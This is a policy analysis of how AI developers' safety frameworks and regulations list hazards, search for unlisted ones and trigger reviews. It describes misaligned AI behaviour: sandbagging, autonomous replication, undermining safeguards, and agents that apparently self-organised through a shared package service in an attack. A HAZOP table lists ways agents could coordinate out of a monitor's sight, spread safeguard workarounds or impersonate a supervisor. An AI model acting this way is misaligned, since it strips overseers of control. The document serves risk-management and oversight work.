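OpenAI can place capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the five criteria in its Research Categories. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced five such categories: long-range autonomy; sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests); autonomous replication and adaptation (surviving and acquiring resources without human help); undermining safeguards; and nuclear and radiological capability.

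The categories contain candidates for OpenAI's main list. OpenAI commits to developing an account of how each capability could cause harm, working on ways to measure it, and publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, receives periodic reviews and can recommend changes to the framework. OpenAI also describes a "potential response" for each category. For example, it could assume a conservative upper bound on the true ability of a model that sandbags, and it would move self-replication to the main list if a model could replicate and sustain itself.

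This is a sensible answer to the problem with "measurable", since somebody is at least responsible for building the missing test. But OpenAI sets no deadline for finishing the work, or for either listing a capability or explaining why not. Most of the categories also have no threshold.

OpenAI put long-range autonomy on the waiting list in April 2025 because the account of its dangers was not mature enough. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI interpreted its framework in a way that made a safeguard for a hazard on the main list depend on long-range autonomy, which it considered not ready for rigorous measurement. This was partly why the dispute was hard to settle. When a reviewer finds a capability on a waiting list, it is worth searching the rest of the plan for safeguards that depend on it.

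### What companies have added and removed

In April 2025, OpenAI split up a broad category called Model Autonomy, moving AI self-improvement onto the main list and the rest onto the waiting list. OpenAI argued that self-improvement was a distinct risk with its own tests, because it could speed up AI progress in ways that are hard to follow.

The company also removed persuasion from the framework. Its reasons were that many of the problems needed solutions at the level of society, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content, and that persuasion did not fit the criteria for severe harm. It planned to address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and its investigations of influence operations.

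*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary published on the forum LessWrong, accepts that society has to respond to persuasion but denies that this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. Its main objection is that persuasion did not even become a Research Category. This is the stronger part of the criticism. A company can reasonably say that a hazard is not ready for the main list, but the Research Categories existed for such hazards, and OpenAI did not explain why persuasion was unsuitable for them.

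Five months later Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that a model reaches this threshold if it could be misused to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. They said the addition built on the company's own research into how generative AI manipulates people. Having done this research, the company felt able to write a threshold, though it still calls it exploratory.

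The two companies seem to disagree less about the facts than about which hazards belong on a list. Google DeepMind accepts that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. It gives these as reasons against very costly security for such a model, but keeps the hazard on its list. Slow harm that society can repair would not meet OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion. Google DeepMind's approach is preferable because a slow harm can still become severe, and a listed hazard gets at least some testing. European rules have since moved OpenAI partly toward this approach, and its Frontier Governance Framework lists manipulation.

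In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, which are thresholds for significant harm set below its existing thresholds for severe harm. Flynn and colleagues say these levels should help the company notice less extreme risks sooner. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, and a model reaches it when the company cannot rule out that the model might significantly undermine human control. The company then has to assess the risk periodically, including from high-risk internal use.

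A lower threshold gives earlier warning only if someone can tell when a model has reached it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises the earlier warning but finds both definitions weak. The two weapons thresholds differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and Google does not explain where one ends and the other begins in practice. The commentary calls the stealth threshold arguably the most important one to get right, but also notably vague, since nobody outside Google can tell which tests would show that a model had reached it.

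In its change log, Anthropic openly describes a threshold that it set too early. The first version of its policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate itself and adapt. Anthropic says it had wanted "some threshold" while it developed a better sense of the threats. In October 2024 it concluded that the level it had first chosen did not call for those safeguards, and that a model reaching it should lead only to more evaluation and faster preparation. In the same update it added a threshold for the ability to do AI research, which could speed up progress so much that the company's evaluations fell behind. If the reasons are sound, these are the changes a company should make as it learns, and the log gives enough of the reasoning for readers to dispute it.

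### The case for lists and the case against

A list gives developers fair notice of which risks a state may fine them for failing to manage. It also makes enforcement easier, because an attorney general can show that a plan has no section on biological weapons much more easily than that a company failed to imagine a risk. If several developers list the same hazard with similar thresholds, evaluators can run the same tests on all their models and compare the results.

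The best argument for a short list, though, is probably that good tests take a lot of work and a company has a limited number of people who can build them. Anthropic found in the first year of its safety policy that testing every three months made its teams favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones, so it lengthened the interval to six months. Each hazard added to a list also takes up staff time. A long list may therefore lead to many shallow tests, which could be worse than a few good ones if the few cover most of the danger.

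The main objection to a list of hazards is that it can allow the release of a model with a dangerous capability that the list omits. Under Google DeepMind's plan, if the company finds that a model has reached none of its thresholds, it will deem the model acceptable for further development and release because, it says, such a model should not have the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. This is a fair inference if the list is complete, but if a dangerous capability is missing, a model that has it can be deemed acceptable because nobody tested for it. Google does promise to keep looking for new areas of risk, but the release of a particular model does not depend on that search.

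Lists are also slow to change. A company can revise its plan in a few weeks, although Google DeepMind is only bound to review its framework once a year, or sooner if something has materially undermined it. A state legislature has to pass another bill to change a list in a statute. Once the list is settled, budgets, tests and staff are assigned to the hazards on it. A team set up to measure biological risk is unlikely to notice a new kind of coordination among agents.

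A developer may also come to revise its list less regularly. In March 2025, Anthropic promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it moved to a stronger set of safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July version does not include that promise, although the Risk Reports partly make up for its absence.

### What happened with lists of dangerous chemicals

Chemical safety has a longer record. In 2002 the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, published *Improving Reactive Hazard Management*, a study of accidents in which chemicals decompose or react with one another out of control. The board found 167 serious incidents in the United States from 1980 to mid-2001, which killed 108 people. More than half involved chemicals that the federal process-safety rules did not cover. Those rules came from the Occupational Safety and Health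 Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which protects the surrounding public.

Both agencies regulated by listing individual substances. OSHA's list included some highly unstable ones, but a fairly stable substance can also react violently when a plant heats it or mixes it with something else. The danger often came from the combination and the conditions, which a list of substances describes badly. AI hazard lists may have the same weakness. Hacking ability, persistence and the ability to coordinate might each seem manageable when tested separately, but the Hugging Face attack needed all three.

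The board also reported that more than 90 percent of the incidents involved hazards already documented in publicly available literature. In this report's terms, most of the hazards were unlisted and very few were undescribed. A more thorough reading of that literature would have found the unlisted ones. This supports checking lists against published sources before trying to anticipate hazards nobody has described.

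The board had no complete record of accidents, so its 167 cases are not a representative sample. The share of accidents outside the lists is also weak evidence of whether the lists worked. If strict rules prevent many accidents with listed chemicals, the remaining accidents will mostly involve unlisted ones, so a high share could partly be a result of the rules working. The study does show that many people died in accidents that the strictest rules did not cover, but not how many more would have died without the lists.

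The board recommended that both agencies extend their rules to reactive hazards. OSHA relied instead on guidance and a voluntary alliance with industry groups, and by 2013 neither agency had made the change. On 17 April of that year a fire at a fertiliser business in West, Texas, set off the ammonium nitrate stored there. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260.

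Ammonium nitrate was on neither agency's process-safety list, although a separate OSHA standard covered its storage. Experts had understood the danger for decades. In 1947, a cargo of ammonium nitrate exploded at Texas City and killed more than 500 people. The EPA's rule did cover the business in West, but because of another chemical on the site, anhydrous ammonia, for which the business had filed a risk plan. Because only the ammonia was on the list, the ammonium nitrate did not get the same scrutiny. When the EPA tightened its rule in January 2017, it still left ammonium nitrate off the list.

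The comparison with AI is imperfect because models, unlike ammonium nitrate, change every few months, and companies can revise their own plans without a federal rulemaking. But the chemical record shows that regulators don't always add a hazard to their list once it is widely known. They left ammonium nitrate off even though it was a well-known explosive and had been the subject of an official study and the cause of a fatal accident.

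### What a reviewer checks

A reviewer can start by testing the rule for adding hazards to the list on a hazard whose status is already known. For example, a reviewer who applies OpenAI's five criteria to manipulation should be able to say which one excludes it from the list. If the developer's reasons do not settle that, something other than the rule decided the matter, and the reviewer should ask what it was. If a criterion requires an existing test, the reviewer should also ask who has to build the test and by when.

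Removing a hazard from the list needs at least as much attention as adding one, because a developer under commercial pressure has more to gain from it. None of the three companies publishes a separate rule for removal. The reviewer can ask what evidence changed, where the hazard is now handled, and who is responsible for it there. When OpenAI removed persuasion, it named other policies that would deal with it, which was better than removing it without comment, but those policies have no thresholds.

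Reviewers can easily calculate the time from first warning to listing, which shows how quickly a developer responds. Persuasion was in OpenAI's first framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind added manipulation 21 months later, in September 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic had gone almost as long without setting a threshold for cyber operations, a concern it had held since October 2024. Some delay is reasonable while researchers work out what to measure, but a developer can release several generations of models in 21 months, so a plan should provide some temporary protection.

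Finally, the reviewer can compare the list with those of other developers and ask for a written reason when a hazard on two or more of those lists is missing from this one. Agreement between lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies read one another's plans. OpenAI acknowledges that it drew partly on Meta's framework for its five criteria. If every developer omits the same hazard, they may all have copied the omission, and a reviewer who compares only company plans will miss the hazard too.

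## Checking the search for hazards not on the list

To find a hazard that every company has left off its list, a developer has to search research papers, incident reports and the behaviour of its own models. In their published plans, developers commit to little of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve plans against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On processes for finding new kinds of risk, all twelve scored between 0 and 10 percent. Amazon and the technology company G42 suggested that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks". None of the twelve plans described a search for hazards outside its existing categories.

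These scores measure written promises, so a company that searches well but doesn't say so in its plan would still score zero. SaferAI also scored the plans against criteria from its own proposal, and several companies have revised their plans since. But a reviewer can hold a company only to what it has written, and at the end of 2025 the companies had written almost nothing about this search.

### The EU Code's procedure, step by step

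The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* goes much further. Signatories always assess the four specified risks, and they look for others in three steps. Suppose a developer wants to know whether agents that organise themselves in large groups, as some did before the Hugging Face attack, pose a systemic risk.

The developer first compiles a list of candidates. The Code gives five broad types of risk to work from: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include major accidents, harm to public mental health, concentration of power and even risks to non-human welfare. The developer must take three kinds of information into account:

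- information that does not depend on any one model, from sources such as literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts or the public;
- information about the model and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses;
- anything relevant that the EU's AI Office, its Scientific Panel or the international network of AI safety institutes has communicated.

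Self-organising agents would get onto the list through the second kind. The attack involved OpenAI's models, but other developers with similar models would have to consider it too.

In the second step, the developer checks whether each candidate risk has three essential characteristics. The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale through the businesses and users that depend on the model. Six more characteristics contribute to the analysis, such as how fast the harm could happen and how hard it would be to reverse. The developer also looks at where the risk comes from, using a list of 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies in how a model behaves) and 13 features of the model's setting. The list fits the example well because it includes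 "colluding" with other AI systems, evading human oversight and interacting with other models.

The third step is to decide which candidates are systemic risks, and the Code gives the least guidance on this step. The developer decides based on the analysis, but the Code sets no weights for the six contributing characteristics and no required level of confidence. The developer in the example could name self-organising groups as a separate risk. It could also add no new risk and treat them as part of loss of control, which is already one of the four specified risks. Either choice is defensible, but the second could make the finding hard to notice under a broad heading. Signatories must write scenarios for every risk they identify, so if the developer makes the second choice, a reviewer can check that at least one loss-of-control scenario involves a group of agents.

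The developer runs tests, estimates risk and sets criteria for what is acceptable only for candidates that pass the third step. Its report to the AI Office must describe the search and the risks identified, but the Code does not expressly require a list of rejected candidates. Without that list, a reviewer cannot tell whether the developer rejected a hazard or never thought of it.

The Code requires open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours", but only as part of analysing a risk that the developer has already identified, so nobody has to test the model without a particular risk in mind. An evaluator studying cyber offence may still notice agents forming groups, and the developer can then add this to its list of candidate risks.

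The AI Office may not have much to contribute either. When the Code came out in 2025, the independent experts who led its drafting issued a statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They praised the Office's staff but said there were too few of them, always working to urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier of AI development". They asked for a foresight unit. An office without one can tell developers little they do not already know and is badly placed to notice hazards their searches have missed.

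### What "foreseeable" leaves out

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on health, safety, rights and society, so it includes effects that have already occurred even if nobody expected them. Other effects count only if someone could reasonably have foreseen them, unless the model's reach alone gives it a significant impact on the market. California's definition, in AGORA's copy of SB 53, covers only a "foreseeable and material risk" and has no equivalent of "actual".

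Both laws probably cover most unlisted hazards that have a published description, because the description is good evidence that a developer could have foreseen the hazard. They leave out many undescribed hazards, because neither definition requires a developer to plan for a hazard it had no reasonable way to anticipate.

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how precisely the developer had to foresee it. In ordinary negligence cases, courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. By that test the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable, but it might not be if a court asked whether the developer could have foreseen the cooperation among the agents. Neither definition specifies which test applies.

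California also excludes some foreseeable harms. The deaths or damage must arise from a single incident and from one of three kinds of conduct by the model. Suppose a model gives forty hospitals slightly wrong advice about drug doses, and two patients die in each. Those eighty deaths would be excluded because they did not arise from a single incident and bad medical advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct. The state's incident reporting rules are broader in one respect. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or injury, whether or not it was foreseeable, so the state could learn of a harm that the developer had no duty to plan for.

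A foreseeability test can also favour a developer that does not look for hazards, because a careless search would reduce its duty if the law covered only what it had actually foreseen. The word "reasonably" in the AI Act points to a stricter standard, which is what a competent developer would have found. The Code adds that signatories should extrapolate trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. But it also lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a new model by treating it as "similarly safe" to an older one. One condition is that the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for harm to occur, which is easy to meet if it searched badly.

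### Open-ended red-teaming

Red-teaming usually begins with a listed hazard, such as help with a biological weapon. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers also run open-ended red-teaming, in which testers explore a model without predefined categories. Both the developer's staff and outsiders would take part, with enough expertise, time and access to the model, and the developer would promise not to suppress what the outsiders found. The testers would look briefly at every oddity, then study more thoroughly those that proved significant, and finally write a detailed account of how these could cause harm.

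Their example is context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A developer might assume that a model's help with biological weapons comes from what it learned in training. Once models can read very long documents, a user can supply the missing knowledge, so keeping dangerous material out of the training data gives less protection. Open-ended testing would reveal this new route to a hazard already on everyone's list, which makes the testing useful even to a developer whose list is complete.

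The proposal leaves open how testers can be systematic without categories. People tend to try whatever occurs to them, and the form of the test limits what they can see. An expert who spends an afternoon talking to one copy of a model won't see what 1,200 agents do over several days. Open-ended testing therefore has to include long runs, large groups of agents and the tools that developers use internally.

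A developer already has much of the material it needs in its training records. OpenAI's records, for example, contained early signs of the July attack. Someone who regularly reads samples of these records, without looking for a particular hazard, could find things that a special test would miss, and this takes far less work than arranging a test.

### Guide words for a message channel

Chemical engineers have a more methodical way to search, called a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a survey of established methods. A team takes one part of a system at a time and writes down what the designers meant it to do. The team then applies guide words, such as "no", "more" and "less", to find ways the part could depart from that intention. For each departure, the team records possible causes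 and consequences, and any existing protection.

For example, the package service in OpenAI's tests was meant to let agents fetch software. One of the usual guide words is "reverse", and the reverse of fetching is putting something into the service. The team would then ask who could read what an agent had put there. Other agents could, so the service can carry messages between them. The team could work this out without knowing much about AI.

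The team can then study the channel itself. Suppose a developer gives fifty agents a shared message channel to report progress on a software project, and an automated monitor reads every message.

| Guide word | Departure from the intention | Possible cause | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The monitor receives no messages | Agents write to a file that the monitor does not read | Agents coordinate unobserved |
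| More | Hundreds of agents use the channel | Another project runs on the same service | One agent's way around a safeguard spreads to all of them |
| As well as | Messages contain passwords as well as progress reports | An agent posts everything it finds | Agents gain access that nobody gave them |
| Part of | Messages arrive without the sender's identity | The service does not check who is writing | An agent poses as the project's supervisor |
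| Reverse | Agents send instructions to the program that assigns their work | The program treats any message as a command | The group pursues a goal that no person set |
| After | Messages remain after their author has stopped running | Nobody clears the channel | New agents continue an abandoned attack |

Each row suggests a protection that doesn't require the developer to predict the agents' goals. The developer could give every project its own service, check identities and clear the channel when a run ends.

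The example makes the method look better than it is, because anyone who fills in such a table after the attack knows which rows matter. A team working beforehand would have had many more rows. Six guide words applied to five features in each of twenty parts give 600 combinations, most of which would be harmless or meaningless. The team would still have had to recognise the important ones.

HAZOP also works only if somebody can write down what a part is for. That is easy for a package service or a message channel but not for a general-purpose model, which has no specified purpose for most of the things it can do. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that such models strain methods developed for bounded, predictable systems. HAZOP is therefore better suited to the equipment around a model than to the model itself. It is still worth using because some of the failures that led to the July attack were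 in that equipment.

### What researchers have not solved

In a paper hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ziosi and colleagues list five open problems in identifying risks. They attribute only one to developers failing to apply what the field already knows. In that case, companies concentrate on a model's capabilities and tendencies, and pay less systematic attention to its settings, tools and users. A reviewer can reasonably demand that companies improve on this now.

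The other four are harder. Established methods are poor at finding both risks that arise from complex interactions and events with no precedent. They also help little in anticipating harm that appears only after other companies have built a model into their products. Finally, researchers do not agree on how to judge whether new safeguards work when they have hardly any record of use.

The paper also describes weaknesses in two popular sources. Incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention and miss more severe ones. Published catalogues of AI risks take a long time to produce and can seem complete when they are not. Developers should still read both, because existing documents can contain a lot of relevant information, as the Chemical Safety Board found with reactive chemicals. But a developer that has checked every entry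 in an incident database still needs to search for events that have never happened.

Nobody has solved these four problems, so a plan that presents its search as complete deserves more suspicion than one that describes a partial method and its gaps.

### Estimating what a search missed

A developer can get a rough idea of how much its search missed by having two teams search separately and comparing their results. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then make a second catch and check what share of it is marked.

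Suppose the first team finds 30 hazards, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team has found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60 percent. If it was equally good at finding all the other hazards, its 24 are also 60 percent of the total, which must then be 40. The calculation is usually written as

30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

Together the teams know of 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 hazards, so about four remain unfound.

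Even under ideal conditions, this figure has a standard error of about three, so the number of missing hazards could easily be one or eight. The figure also doesn't measure how serious the missing hazards are.

A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the teams' successes are independent, meaning that a hazard the first team found is no easier for the second team to find than any other. In practice, some hazards are obvious to everyone. Suppose there are 40 real hazards, half of them obvious and half obscure, and each team finds 90 percent of the obvious ones and 20 percent of the obscure ones, or 18 + 4 = 22. On average, about 17 will be on both lists, nearly all of them obvious. The estimate is then 22 × 22 / 17, or about 28. Since the teams have found 27 hazards between them, they would conclude that only one or two remain, when 13 do.

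Some hazards may be impossible for either team to find. If both teams test only single agents, neither will list hazards that arise from groups of agents, and the estimate will be the same whether there are none of these hazards or a hundred. Shared blind spots like this make the estimate too low. They are likely at an AI company, where both teams have probably read the same papers and may be using the same model to help them search. A reviewer should usually treat the estimate as a minimum.

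The developer can reduce the problem by making the teams different. One could read training records while the other runs a HAZOP, with people from different professions on each. Teams that look in different places will find fewer of the same hazards, which may make the estimate too high, but an overestimate is safer than an underestimate.

Somebody also has to decide when two differently worded entries describe the same hazard, and a few of these decisions change the result a lot. If the person comparing the lists matches three more pairs, the overlap rises to 21 and the estimated total falls to about 34. The teams then know of 33 distinct hazards between them, so the estimated number missing drops from four to about one. An outsider should do the matching, because the developer benefits from a low estimate.

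### A duty to deal with recognised hazards

US workplace law has combined lists with an open duty since 1970. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, writes detailed standards for particular dangers. For everything else, the "general duty clause" requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The D.C. Circuit's *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014) cites a congressional committee's explanation that the clause protects workers in circumstances so unusual that no standard yet covers them. To prove a violation, the government must establish four things:

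1. An activity or condition in the workplace presented a hazard to an employee.
2. The employer or its industry recognised it as a hazard.
3. The hazard was likely to cause, or did cause, death or serious physical harm.
4. There was a feasible way to eliminate the hazard or materially reduce it.

On 24 February 2010, a killer whale named Tilikum pulled the trainer Dawn Brancheau into the pool during a performance at SeaWorld's theme park in Orlando, and she drowned. The agency had no standard for working with killer whales, so it relied on the general duty clause. SeaWorld argued that its training and safety programme controlled the danger well enough that no recognised hazard remained.

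The court disagreed by two votes to one, and much of the evidence came from SeaWorld's own files. Incident reports described whales biting trainers and pulling them into the water, sometimes without the warning signs that trainers had learned to watch for. Managers had repeatedly urged caution. SeaWorld also had special rules for Tilikum, who had killed a trainer at another park in 1991. The court took these precautions as evidence that SeaWorld knew Tilikum was dangerous, not that it had made him safe. The penalty was only $7,000, because the judge who first heard the case found the violation was not wilful.

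A similar duty for AI developers would cover many unlisted hazards. OpenAI's staff came across the agents' message board twice before testing resumed in July, so the company could hardly have called that hazard unrecognised. But the duty would not cover a hazard that nobody had described. It would also be narrower than a foreseeability test in one way, because the general duty clause applies only to hazards that somebody has recognised, and a hazard can be foreseeable before anyone has foreseen it.

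The regulator would also need to define the hazard carefully. SeaWorld pointed to an earlier case in which an administrative law judge had defined the hazard as the "possibility" that a chemical would accumulate. No employer could eliminate that possibility without closing the plant, and the D.C. Circuit explained that a recognised hazard must involve something the employer can control. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty if it cited a developer for "the possibility of unexpected capabilities". It would do better to cite a condition the developer can change, such as a service that agents in different tests can all write to.

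The workplace agency has since proposed narrowing the clause. According to the National Law Review, the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2025) would exclude hazards that are inseparable from the core of an inherently risky professional activity, if eliminating them would fundamentally alter the activity. An AI developer could argue that hacking ability is a hazard of this kind, because the skills that let a model find a flaw in software also help it write good code. Lawmakers who copy the clause should decide in advance whether to accept that argument.

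### Whether the duty discourages written records

SeaWorld's incident reports helped the government win its case, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that employees should discuss their worries but not write them down. That would especially harm a search for new hazards, which often depends on connecting small observations by different people, as OpenAI's missed warnings showed.

The danger is smaller for well-known hazards. Industry recognition is enough to satisfy the second element, so a company gains little by keeping quiet about a hazard its competitors have already described. It gains the most when only it has seen the hazard, as is usual with a new capability in an unreleased model. However, SeaWorld kept detailed reports even though the clause was decades old, because it used them to improve its training. This is only one company, and we don't know how many others wrote less.

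Confidentiality is one possible remedy. California's public records law exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use and employees' reports. This protects a developer from embarrassment, but the state can still use the documents against the developer. The EU Code's signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This helps after an incident but does not cover a concern someone noted during a search.

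A regulator could also offer leniency. In US aviation, pilots who promptly report their unintentional mistakes to a confidential programme can avoid some penalties. An AI regulator could promise not to use a written concern as proof of a violation if the developer recorded it promptly and then dealt with it. Without the second condition, a company could write down every hazard it could think of, do nothing about them and still claim protection.

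Legally requiring developers to document their search is probably the more effective remedy, because leaving the file empty would then be a violation and no longer the safe choice. Staff may respond by writing bland entries that nobody could use against the company. A reviewer can check for this by interviewing some of the people who took part in the search and comparing their recollections with the file.

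### Lists or open duties

Lawyers have long debated a more general form of this choice. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes laws by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide in advance what a rule requires, as with a speed limit, but leave courts to decide afterwards much of what a standard requires, as with a ban on driving too fast for the conditions. Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules make more sense for situations that arise often and in similar forms.

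An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to AI hazards. Suppose a regulator needs 400 days of work to write a detailed rule for one hazard and 5 days to apply it to each model. An open duty takes 10 days to write but 45 days to apply to each model, because someone has to work out each time what the developer should have done. The rule takes 390 more days to write but saves 40 days per model, so it requires less total work from the tenth model on. If developers release 24 models a year, they reach the tenth in five months. But if the hazard changes so quickly that the regulator has to completely rewrite the rule every three months, each version applies to only six models, and the rule always takes more work than the open duty.

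Kaplow's analysis supports listing biological weapons, because they come up with every new frontier model and much of the testing work for them is already done. It supports an open duty for a capability that has appeared only once. It also shows that open duties force developers to guess how a regulator will later judge their search. A company that guesses wrong may search too little or waste effort on hazards that nobody else takes seriously.

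Jonas Schuett and colleagues apply a similar distinction to advanced AI in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). They recommend starting with high-level principles, with regulators closely supervising how developers follow them, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves. They reason that AI risks are poorly understood and change quickly, many safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to improve those practices.

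Close supervision is the weak point. If nobody checks how a developer applies a principle, the decision stays with the developer, so Schuett and colleagues want governments to build up their capacity urgently. The complaint from the Code's drafters in 2025 suggests that the EU adopted an open duty before it had enough people to check how companies carried it out. Until regulators have those people, it seems best to keep the duty open but set specific rules for the record of the search. A regulator with few experts can still check whether a developer documented its search, gave reasons for rejecting candidate hazards and used outside testers. When the same candidate keeps appearing in different companies' records, the regulator can add it to the list.

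### What a reviewer asks for

The reviewer begins with the record of the search. Ziosi and colleagues say that a risk register should document the search's scope, assumptions and methods, and every later change. For AI, the record of scope should state which version of the model the team examined, which tools it had and how many agents ran together, because a search that covered single agents in a chat window provides little evidence about hundreds of agents in a test.

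The reviewer next checks why the developer excluded the risks it considered and rejected. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 percent for explaining why they had excluded a kind of risk. Cohere scored lower, but it did say that it excluded self-replication and nuclear and radiological risks because studies of their likelihood are not methodologically mature. Because Cohere wrote its reason down, a reviewer can dispute it on the grounds that immature research leaves a risk uncertain and doesn't show that it is small.

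Campos and colleagues would allow a developer to exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. This is probably too strict, since experts disagree about so many AI risks that a developer would have to assess nearly all of them in full. A more practical test is to have an independent expert reconsider a random sample of the risks the developer excluded. If the expert would have kept several of them, the reviewer has reason to reexamine the rest.

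The reviewer also needs to know who took part in the search. The people who run training and testing systems matter as much as specialists in particular hazards, because they are often the first to see something odd. If outsiders took part, the reviewer should ask how much time and access they had, and whether the developer could stop them from publishing.

Finally, the developer should be able to say what rule it used for ending the search and confirm that it chose the rule beforehand. A good rule would be to continue until a set number of sessions in a row has produced no new serious hazard, rather than stopping because the release date has arrived. Even 100 sessions without a discovery give limited assurance, because new hazards could still turn up in as much as about 3 percent of similar sessions, at the 95 percent confidence level, and people may use a released model millions of times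 a day.

When a search finds no hazards, the reviewer can ask for a test of the search. Someone outside the search team trains a copy of the model to behave in an unusual and potentially harmful way, and the team searches that copy without knowing what to look for. If the team misses the planted behaviour, its finding nothing in the real model is only weak evidence that the model has no hazards of the kind it was looking for.

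## Checking what the plan requires when something new appears

If a thorough search turns up a capability that nobody has tested for, the plan's process commitments determine what the developer does next. Critics object that such commitments are empty. A developer that promises to reassess its safeguards "as appropriate" can keep the promise by doing nothing, because it also decides what is appropriate.

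### Which promises have content

The objection holds for many promises but not all, and a reviewer can use a simple test to tell which. A process commitment has content only if some describable event would oblige the developer to do something it otherwise wouldn't. The description doesn't have to name a hazard. An agent in training reaching the internet is a describable event, even if nobody knows why the agent did it or what harm could follow.

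In August 2026 OpenAI adopted a rule that passes this test. When its monitoring system detects that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule would have required staff to stop the run they let continue after an alert in June, if the system had given that alert its highest priority.

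Other commitments look specific but are too vague to apply consistently. OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement refers to a fivefold acceleration in "generational improvement" that lasts for several months. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on LessWrong, calls this "hardly falsifiable", because OpenAI defines neither a generation nor the number of months. The post adds that plausible values for even the best-measured trend, the efficiency of training methods, span a factor of about three. Two honest employees could therefore disagree about which observation would show that a model had crossed the threshold.

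Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, defends vague commitments as first versions that a company can try out and improve. He suggests that critics focus less on missing rigour and more on how often companies revise their plans and whether they resolve the open questions they list. This was a good argument when plans were new and waiting for rigorous ones might have meant having none. But a company can also loosen its commitments when it revises them, so a reviewer who allows for early vagueness can still check whether more commitments pass the test in the latest version than in the one before.

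The reviewer can invent five events and ask the head of research and an on-call engineer, separately, what the plan would require them to do in each case. If their answers differ, the outcome will depend on who is on duty.

A commitment can pass the test without being useful. A promise to hold a meeting within a day of any incident would pass, but holding a meeting does not stop a model. The reviewer also has to check whether the trigger would come early enough and whether the default action would limit the harm.

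### Fixed dates and the eightfold change

The simplest trigger for a review is a date. California requires developers to review their plans at least once a year. Signatories of the European Commission's Code assess their whole plan at least every 12 months, counting from when they put the model on the market. They also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Compliance with these deadlines is easy to check, but models may change a great deal between reviews.

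METR's measure of task length gives a rough idea of how much capabilities can grow between reviews. Task length is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If it doubles every *d* months, then over *T* months it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*). With a doubling time of four months, task length grows eightfold (2^3) between yearly reviews and about 2.8-fold (2^1.5) between half-yearly ones. A developer that wrote its plan for agents capable of an hour's work would, by the next annual review, be applying it to agents capable of a full day's work.

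The doubling time is quite uncertain. METR has estimated it at about seven months for models released since 2019 and about three months for those released since 2024.

| Task length doubles every | Growth in six months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold |

METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, so it is hard to tell whether the best models are still on the trend. There is some evidence for the faster rates. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But this estimate covers only one company, and danger need not grow in proportion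 to task length. An eightfold increase in length might add little to a model's help with biological weapons, while a small increase might let it finish a cyberattack it used to abandon halfway.

Even so, a yearly review looks too slow at any of these rates, and the review itself adds delay. If a developer takes two months to assess and rewrite its plan, the old plan remains in force for 14 months. Task length grows about elevenfold in that time if it doubles every four months. Reviewing everything every four months would limit growth between reviews to one doubling, but Anthropic's experience with quarterly testing suggests that staff would do each review less thoroughly.

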